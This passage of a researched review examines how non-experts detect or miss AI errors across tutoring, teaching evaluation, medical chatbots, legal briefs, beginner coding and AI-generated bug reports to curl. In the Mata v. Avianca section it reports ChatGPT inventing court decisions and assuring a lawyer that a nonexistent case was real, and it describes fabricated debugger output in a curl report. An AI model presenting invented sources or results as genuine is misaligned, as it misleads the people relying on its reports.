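| Wrong answers where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

The untrained people followed the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but also made them lose more right answers when it was wrong. For every 20 replies, they gained about 1.8 right answers from the AI's correct labels and lost about one to its wrong ones. The tutors gained 1.1 and lost 0.7.

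The columns without AI in the last row show that people working alone also failed on more than half of the replies that the AI got wrong. Untrained people failed on 80% of these replies with the AI, but it accounts for only about 26 percentage points of that, and for 18 points of the tutors' failures. Someone who saw only the results with AI would blame it for far too many of the failures, which is the risk with the mammogram figures.

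These numbers also suggest that, if people reacted the same way at other error rates, the AI would stop helping both groups once roughly 30% of its labels were wrong. People would probably become more suspicious before that point, but the mammogram experiment, in which the same share of suggestions was wrong, gives little reason to count on it.

Without the AI, the tutors did no better at the task than the untrained people, though Chen and colleagues describe them as experts who rely too little on AI. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, so training was not the only difference between the groups.

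The tutors rejected 30% of the wrong labels and 18% of the right ones, while the untrained people rejected 20% and 11%. Both pairs of rates give a *d′* of about 0.4, so the tutors caught more errors only because they disagreed more often, like the second group in the hypothetical trial at the end of the previous section. Training may have given them more confidence to object, or they may have had it already, but it hadn't made them better at telling wrong labels from right ones.

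For both groups, comparing their unaided answers with the AI's labels would have separated wrong labels from right ones better than their judgments did after they saw the labels. The unaided answers conflicted with about half of the wrong labels and about a quarter of the right ones, which gives a *d′* of roughly 0.65. Seeing the AI's answer first seems to have weakened the only independent check these people had, their own opinion.

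### Teachers who scored first

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested what happens when people form that opinion beforehand. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from one to five on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw EduPanel's scores with its reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that EduPanel could be wrong, but did not mention having replaced some of its scores with others at least two points away.

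The teachers caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors, meaning they clearly disagreed with the score, and they disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right. Those rates give a *d′* of about 1.1, far higher than either group's in the tutoring study. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode about 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, a *d′* of about 0.3.

The planted errors were fairly easy, however, because Dong and colleagues kept only those that a viewer could verify from the video. Even so, the teachers caught just 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%). The study had no novice group, so it can't show how much of the teachers' success came from teaching experience.

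The teachers seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can detect an error without acting on it. But a teacher who has already scored a video should keep her score when the AI's is bad, so the low rate of revision is a fault mainly where the AI was right and the teacher was wrong. The teachers' average error did fall modestly when they saw the unaltered AI scores, from 0.87 points to 0.73, though some of that could come from scoring the same videos twice.

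The planted errors did little damage. The teachers gave 312 scores alongside planted errors and revised about 66 of them, roughly 11 toward the false score. They missed more than half of the errors, so catching errors can't explain why most scores were unaffected. The teachers already had scores of their own and mostly kept them. In this task, experience may help more by letting people reach a usable answer before the AI gives one than by helping them spot its errors.

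Experience in one subject also doesn't help people catch mistakes in another. In one video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 teachers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The teachers would probably also have accepted the mistake if EduPanel had made it in its own comments.

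## People without medical or legal training relying on chatbots

People who ask a chatbot about a pain in the side rarely have an answer of their own to compare with the reply, whereas the teachers who tested EduPanel had scored each video before they saw the AI's score. These users also have to supply the facts, much as the operators in the thyroid study had to choose the frame. If they leave something out, the chatbot's reply can be sensible given what they wrote and still mislead them.

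### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they were ill and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

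Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

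| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of the final answers named a relevant condition. The control group did significantly better, at 47% according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. About 43% of all participants chose the right course of action, with no significant difference between those with and without a chatbot. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

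Comparing the participants with the models alone is a little unfair, because the models received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient has. The control group is a better comparison. Its members did the same task with ordinary tools, and they did as well as the chatbot users or better.

### Where the right answers went

The chatbots sometimes missed the right condition because people left out information. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario described a pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came,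 any of which might have pointed to gallstones.

Even more correct answers were lost after the chatbot replied. If the models named a relevant condition in 69% of conversations and participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, about half of the participants who saw a relevant suggestion left it out of their final answer. The share is higher if some participants thought of a relevant condition themselves.

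Participants also did not choose well among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Picking at random would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

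Unlike people in the imaging studies, who overrelied on the AI and mostly accepted what it marked, the Oxford participants dropped good suggestions along with bad ones. People can miss many errors and also reject much of the sound advice. A warning to be more skeptical would do little for someone who already discards half of the good advice.

The models also made mistakes, some of which people could notice without medical knowledge. One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, which any adult in the UK could see was wrong. In two other conversations, the reply focused on a single term from the person's message that was not central to the scenario, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other.

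Other errors gave users no sign that anything was wrong. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The first had no reason to think this detail mattered, and resting in the dark sounds like reasonable advice for a headache. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started.

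A few participants handled the chatbot well. One redirected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and reached the right conclusion. Another deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the model suggested. This is close to an independent check, because the person tests the suggestion against a fact they already know, and it takes no medical training to think of. But two participants seem to have judged the chatbot by its manner, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

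Participants had some sense of when they were wrong, as they were more confident in their choice of action when it was right. Still, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they had done no better at choosing a course of action and had named fewer of the relevant conditions.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

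The Oxford participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and models have improved considerably since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit. There is some reason for doubt, since the models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions in several cases where participants using them scored below 20%.

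Tests with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, also overestimated how well real people would do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tests a new model only on exams or simulated patients could therefore miss the trouble real people have using it.

Trials with real people have not yet answered this question. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chat, partly to test whether a model that asks follow-up questions produces a better list of possible diagnoses. Better questions would help people supply information they would otherwise leave out. But the study scores the AI's list, not what users conclude from it, and the Oxford participants lost more right answers at that step than by leaving out information.

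*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025) is closer to the Oxford design. The trial enrolled 6,360 people, who looked up health information with either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. Its registry entry lists it as completed in July 2025 but reports no outcomes.

In a 2025 trial by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople got better at judging how urgently a case needed care when they used a symptom-checking app, but not when they used a language model. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the app and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with the language model. Symptom-checking apps usually ask set questions, so users don't have to know which symptoms to report. The app may also have given better advice, because the researchers had chosen a high-performing one.

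Chatbots may not be much better than laypeople at judging how urgently someone needs medical care. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that language models on their own were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. A layperson who was right 62.4% of the time would therefore do worse by following a model that was right 57.8% of the time.

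Newer models can also be inconsistent. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin found that in 42% of cases, GPT-5 gave right advice on some attempts and wrong advice on others. A user who asks once sees only one answer. Asking again has the same limits as freezing a second frame in the thyroid study.

The same article describes chatbots that mostly advise people to see a doctor. An unnecessary appointment is usually a less serious error than staying home with a bleed around the brain, and a layperson could learn to allow for this tendency. But advice that hardly varies gives little help with the decision, and the user still can't tell which recommendations to seek care are urgent.

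If newer chatbots close the gap, they may do so by asking better questions and giving one clear answer instead of a list. Fewer people would then discard good advice, but more would probably accept bad advice too, unless clarity somehow helps them tell good advice from bad.

### Ratings of doubtful medical answers

In the Oxford study, people had to write the question, understand the reply and make a decision. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) isolated the middle step by asking people to rate finished answers. The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%).

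In one experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

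The raters called 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid, and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Treating these as a catch rate and a false-alarm rate gives a *d′* of about 0.5, so people could somewhat tell the two apart, but they accepted nearly everything. They also tended to say they were more likely to look for further information after a low-accuracy answer than after a high-accuracy one, though these differences were not significant.

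Not all of the low-accuracy answers were wrong, however. Each physician could rate an answer yes, maybe or no, and an AI answer that received one yes and three maybes counted as low accuracy. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them stricter. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. An unbiased expert might therefore have accepted some of the answers that the public appeared to misjudge.

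Participants may have preferred the AI's answers to the doctors' more for their writing than for their medical content. They found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some were hurried and full of typos. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A layperson could easily mistake this vagueness for sensible caution.

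GPT-3 is very old by now, and the raters were imagining someone else's problem. People with a real symptom might read more carefully, or might be too worried to. A more lasting problem is that researchers often don't ask laypeople to spot errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople read the same chatbot answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. The physicians rated medical accuracy and potential harm and flagged invented facts. The laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were, but they weren't asked to flag invented facts, so the study didn't measure how often laypeople catch them.

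### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

Medical knowledge and training in how AI fails should both help people reject bad medical advice. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited physicians who had both. NEJM Clinician reports that the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians had error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

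The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The share who put the right diagnosis first was also 18.3 points lower in the group with flawed advice. These figures, from Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*, are averages over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. About 30% of the physicians didn't consult the chatbot, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

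Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial, like the mammogram experiment with simulated suggestions, had no unaided condition. The difference that Patel calls a loss from exposure to AI could partly reflect help that only the first group got.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of skin conditions, avoids this problem by recording each decision twice. Each of the 46 physicians made 16 such paired decisions. The model's answers came with passages from its sources, and the invitation did not mention that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when it was wrong.

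Like novices, image readers with years of training follow a chatbot's mistakes, and a 20-hour course was not enough to prevent it. But physicians start from a much better position. The physicians in Pakistan scored around 71% even with flawed advice, though their task was easier than a patient's because they had a written case that already contained the relevant facts. Nobody tested whether they would have left out the sudden start of the headache, and it seems unlikely that many would have.

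Physicians share some of the Oxford participants' trouble using good advice. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, while the model alone did better than both. Not knowing what to tell the model seems to be the problem most specific to novices. Novices may also be worse than physicians at choosing among the model's suggestions, but no study here gave both groups the same list.

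### Invented cases in court

Medical errors are hard for a layperson to check because checking them takes medical knowledge. A chatbot drafting a legal argument may cite court decisions that do not exist, but this error is easier to check. Each citation gives a name, a year and usually a court, so anyone who can use a search box can look for the decision. If people caught errors whenever checking was easy, invented citations would rarely reach a judge.

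Material invented by AI reaches judges several times a day. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. NPR (2025) reported that he had collected 206 such decisions by July 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,352 by April 2026 and 2,184 on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The list grew by roughly 130 cases a month in the first period and 140 a month in the second, though the growth partly depends on how quickly Charlotin hears of cases, including older ones.

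The database lists only errors that the person filing missed and someone else caught, so it can't show how often filers catch invented citations themselves. If someone looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, the case never appears. Cases are also missing when nobody notices the invented citation, or when the court notices but doesn't mention it. Charlotin also leaves out mere accusations, and told NPR that there are probably many more cases than the list contains.

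The list includes both lawyers and people representing themselves. Their numbers would not show which group checks less, because how many filings each group prepares with AI is unknown. Two early decisions show more about what goes wrong, and the problem in neither case was simply that someone didn't bother to check.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in a federal court in New York, a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research an airline passenger's claim over a knee injury, and the brief cited several decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had searched for the full text of one of them and couldn't find it. He told the judge that he cited it anyway because he did not believe ChatGPT could make up a case. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations.

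The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases. When the court ordered copies, Schwartz and his colleague submitted texts that ChatGPT had written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 after finding that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

Schwartz had the skill to check whether the case existed, and his search correctly found nothing. Of the three steps of suspecting, checking and acting, he failed at the last. He explained the missing case away because lawyers know that some decisions are unpublished or hard to get. A layperson might not have thought of that excuse, so this is one of the few instances where a little expertise may have made an error easier to overlook.

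In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber represented herself before a British tax tribunal, appealing a penalty for not reporting a taxable property sale. She submitted nine decisions in which taxpayers with similar excuses had won, and said they came from a friend in a solicitor's office. The tax authority's representative could not find them, and the tribunal concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had generated them. The tribunal dismissed her appeal but accepted that she did not know the decisions were invented or how to check them on its own website or other legal websites.

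Harber asked how the tribunal could be confident that the tax authority's own cases were genuine. The tribunal pointed out that the authority had supplied full copies and that the decisions were on public websites. She had needed to check her own cases the same way. Looking up a case takes little legal skill, but it does take knowing that such websites exist and that a real decision will normally be on one of them. A court could tell people this in two sentences on the form they fill in, and could add that they should leave out any case they can't find.

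Courts now have less patience with people who should know better. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." The judge also ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course in using AI for legal work, but partly granted the motion that contained the errors. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. So a won case, like a usable heart scan, is not good evidence of careful checking.

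In court, an opponent also has every reason to look up the citations, and a judge may do so too. These checks catch errors, but Linda Kevins, a judge in New York, warned in a January ruling that they waste the opponent's and the court's time and money, and that bogus opinions can harm the reputation of the judges named on them. A person whom GPT-4o advises to lie down in a dark room has no opponent with a reason to check the advice.

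Checking that a cited case exists also catches only one kind of error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a change to one state's court rules that requires people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Harber could have learned in a few minutes how to check that a decision exists. Checking that it is accurately cited is harder, because a real decision may not support the argument. A person has to read the decision, separate the ruling from the judge's side remarks and know whether a later court overturned it.

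Specialized legal research tools, which search a library of real documents before answering, do not remove this problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of such tools' answers. The article's definition of hallucination includes answers that cite a real source for a claim the source does not support. As tools get better at citing decisions that exist, these errors will probably make up a larger share of those that remain. People without legal training would then have fewer errors to catch, but searching for a cited decision to confirm that it exists would no longer be enough to catch them.

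## Beginners writing software with AI

A beginner who asks an AI for code can run it and see what happens. A person who asks about a headache can't test the answer this way. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops and prints an error message, usually within seconds, so the beginner can see that something has gone wrong without knowing any programming. Failed tests also make errors visible.

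A program with a silent error still runs and appears to work. Some silent errors change the result, and people can notice them if they know what the result should be. A shop owner who knows her prices may notice that an app subtracts a discount twice. Others change nothing that an ordinary user sees. For example, a web form can work normally for customers while letting an attacker read the customer database.

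One piece of code can contain both kinds of error. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a participant asked an AI for a function that signs messages cryptographically. The code was missing the line that loads a library, a package of ready-made functions. The participant worked this out from the error message, added the line, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed them. The code was still insecure, which tests of whether it could sign a message did not reveal.

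### Less secure code and more confidence

Perry and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five short programming tasks in which security mattered. Participants had to be able to read a simple loop but didn't need to know anything about security. Thirty-three could use Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how many answers were secure, including some that did not work properly.

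| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The direction is the same in four of the five tasks, but the group without AI was so small that 43% of it is only six people. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056). One of the most striking comparisons is also doubtful because the figures in the paper's text and table differ. According to the text, 36% of the AI group and 7% of the others left the database open to an attack in which someone types commands into a form. The table gives the second figure as 21%, and a gap that small could easily be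 due to chance.

On every task, people with the AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the AI group, those who trusted the AI least did best. On the folder task, trust averaged 4.0 among people whose answers were insecure and 1.5 among those whose answers were secure. Of the secure answers, 87% differed considerably from anything the AI had produced. Distrust may have made people check the AI's work, or people who knew about security may have both distrusted the AI and known what to change.

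Other early experiments found smaller effects. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites one by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with AI suggestions produced only about 10% more security bugs than people without them. The 2024 paper also describes how an attacker can hide an error that a beginner would otherwise notice. AI assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Normally the installation fails and the beginner sees it, but if an attacker has published a malicious package under the invented name, the installation succeeds.

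### Twenty of 21 students finished

Visible errors show that something is wrong but often not what it is. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first programming course write a program that reads a list of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The researchers tracked their eye movements, and an automatic checker ran each submitted program on test cases.

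All but one of the 21 students finished within 35 minutes, but ten had struggled, which a teacher would not have known from the programs alone. Based on the individual times in the paper, those ten took 23 minutes on average, compared with 12 for the rest. One student misread the task and began writing a program to count even and odd numbers, which Copilot completed. The checker rejected the program, and when the student asked ChatGPT why, it pointed out that some variables had no starting value. This was a real fault, but after it was fixed the program still did the wrong task. The student noticed the mistake after rereading the instructions several more times, and then needed only three minutes to finish.

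Prather and colleagues also found that struggling students accepted more of Copilot's suggestions than students without difficulties did, and often reworked or deleted them later. The individual figures give acceptance rates of about 33% and 25%, respectively. The paper prints 34.1% and 24.5%, apparently because it counts the student who failed among those without difficulties. Several struggling students, though, accepted only about one suggestion in five, and found the constant offers so distracting that they lost their train of thought.

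Some students finished with what the researchers call an illusion of competence. One pasted the whole problem into ChatGPT, copied the structure of its answer, and said afterwards that it had helped "validate my initial problem solving". Another described ChatGPT as a personal tutor but copied its code and then asked the researcher how a loop stops. The researchers inferred the illusion by comparing interviews with recordings, but did not test what the students understood. AI did not cause all of the students' difficulties, since an earlier study of 31 students working without AI had already found five of the eight that Prather and colleagues describe.

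### Building software without reading the code

Codex and the Copilot of 2023 are out of date, and many people now build whole applications without looking at the code. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this "vibe coding". *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that the term now covers both professionals who work with coding agents and people with no programming background who describe an app to a service such as Replit. It warns that the second group may struggle to find security holes in their apps.

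Running the program is often the only check these users make. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blog posts and similar informal sources, calls this "run-and-see validation" and describes people who assume a program is correct because it runs. When an error does appear, they tend to paste it back into the AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study of livestreamed sessions in which one person pasted 31 error messages in a row. Current coding agents often run the code and fix such errors themselves. This helps beginners, but the errors left in the programs they receive are more likely to be ones that produce no error message.

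Even recent AI systems make plenty of mistakes when they write software. *FlowCheck* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable to build the same four web applications, including a shop with promotional codes and an image gallery. Each system first generated the application, then added a feature, reorganized the code and changed a feature. The researchers had written down beforehand what each version should do, and they found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

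A beginner could adapt their method. Even if she can't read the code, she can write down what the app should do before she sees it and test each point again after every change. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary-school professor who did something similar. She is not a programmer, and the AI made significant mistakes, but she wrote a specification in Romanian, had the AI build the app, tested it and got its bugs corrected without expert help. She is one of the paper's authors, and one success can't show how often others fail. Still, the case is good evidence that someone who knows what a program is for can catch errors in what it does, although that knowledge wouldn't help her find a security hole.

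Beginners seem to know that AI code can be faulty. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders and found that people who could not code, novice programmers and professionals had broadly similar views of the quality of AI code, including its limitations. It concludes that vibe coding lets more people make software without making them equally able to evaluate it. If so, non-coders expect faults but are less able to find them.

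It is less clear how beginners behave when they encounter an error. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced students mostly wrote more prompts, while advanced students more often reviewed and changed the code. *Vibe coding* (2025), an analysis of recorded sessions, concluded that expertise is essential, but the sessions included only experienced programmers. None of these studies gave programmers and non-programmers the same faulty application and counted the faults each group found. The applications from *FlowCheck* would suit such a test because their failures are already known.

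### Learning a library with or without AI

If beginners learn to program while an AI helps them, they may later be able to catch its errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much people learn this way. They did the research through Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant.

Their 52 participants were freelance or professional programmers who wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had seven or more years of coding experience. But none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, so they were novices at this task. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Both groups could search the web.

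The researchers gave participants up to 35 minutes for two tasks and told them to work as fast as possible. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. The second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors in code, read code and explain the library's main ideas. In two earlier pilots, at least a quarter of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

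The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's post on the experiment. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect size, *d* = 0.74, means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had worked without AI would have the higher score about 70% of the time. People with AI were not significantly faster on average, but they all finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

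The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to identify and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and only one with it. Some errors came from misusing Trio, for instance by forgetting to make the program wait for a function to finish, and fixing these requires understanding how the library works. Visible errors therefore give people practice with quick outcome feedback, and an assistant that writes correct code takes most of this practice away.

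From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted participants in the AI group by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
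| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to find errors or confirm that their code was right. They seem to have been the most concerned with checking, but they relied on the AI to do it, so they had no independent check and didn't learn how to make one.

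The table can't show that asking for explanations causes better learning, because people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. But two other studies described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) show the same split. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's main result. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than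 hints. Participants in these studies also chose how to use the AI, so an experiment that assigned people to ask for explanations would be more convincing.

Shen and Tamkin's result is only indirect evidence about whether beginners catch errors. The assistant could produce correct code for both tasks, so participants had little wrong guidance to catch. The debugging questions also told them that there was an error to look for, so the quiz tested whether they could check code, not whether they would have suspected it. A beginner who does badly on such questions will probably miss silent errors too, but one who does well may still accept faulty code if nothing prompts her to look.

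The experiment lasted about an hour, and a programmer who uses Trio for months may catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, since a person can use an agent without writing code or even composing detailed questions, but they did not test this. Participants in the AI group reported learning less than the others did, and some wrote that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Some of Prather's students, by contrast, misjudged how much they had understood, perhaps because they had much less experience.

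### Reports to the curl project

Some beginners use AI to find faults in other people's software. Curl, a free program for transferring data, runs in phones, cars, games consoles and many other devices. Its maintainers used to pay $500 to $10,000 to anyone who reported a genuine vulnerability, a fault an attacker could exploit. People who knew little about security could use a chatbot to produce a professional-looking report in minutes.

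*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of an attack on curl's handling of a web protocol. The report included demonstration code and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads the project, spent far too much time on it. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the debugger output was made up. Stenberg adds in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that the crash described in the report doesn't happen.

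The reporter could have discovered this without being able to judge the argument. A search of curl's public code would have shown that the function was missing, just as a search would have exposed the invented court cases. Running the demonstration would have produced no crash. But many reporters seem to have believed that ChatGPT would find a real security problem if they asked it for one. When the maintainers asked questions, some reporters passed on the chatbot's apologetic replies.

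| Period | Share of reports that were genuine vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Before the wave of AI reports | About one in six |
| First half of 2025 | About 5% |
| Early 2026 | One in 20 or 30 |
| April 2026 | 15–16% |

Stenberg's post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that about 20% of the security reports in 2025 were worthless AI output, or "AI slop". Only 5% were genuine, so most of the bad reports were not obviously from an AI, though the maintainers suspected that AI had played a part in many of them. Three or four people worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. At 20 reports per genuine vulnerability, the team spent at least 30 working hours for each one.

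The maintainers tried several remedies. They asked reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and shamed some publicly, which helped a little. Early in 2026 they stopped paying for reports, which seemed to make little difference in the first days.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop reports were no longer a problem by April, although nearly every report involved AI and twice as many arrived as in 2025. People from other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools explain more of the change than the end of curl's payments does. Some careless reporters may also have given up once curl stopped paying, but nothing indicates that those who remained had become better at judging what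 the AI told them.

The AI also began to supply working reproducers, short programs that trigger the fault. A reporter can run one and see whether curl misbehaves, which makes it easier to spot an error in a claim that only an expert could otherwise assess. But a reproducer doesn't show whether an attacker could gain anything from the fault. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that AI is still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, as are human reporters.

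Accurate reports were also hard work for curl's maintainers, because they could no longer dismiss most of them. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) that the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October they released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious. That month, after a period of about ten reports a day, they made all reports of low and medium severity public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes the change as part of a survival strategy.

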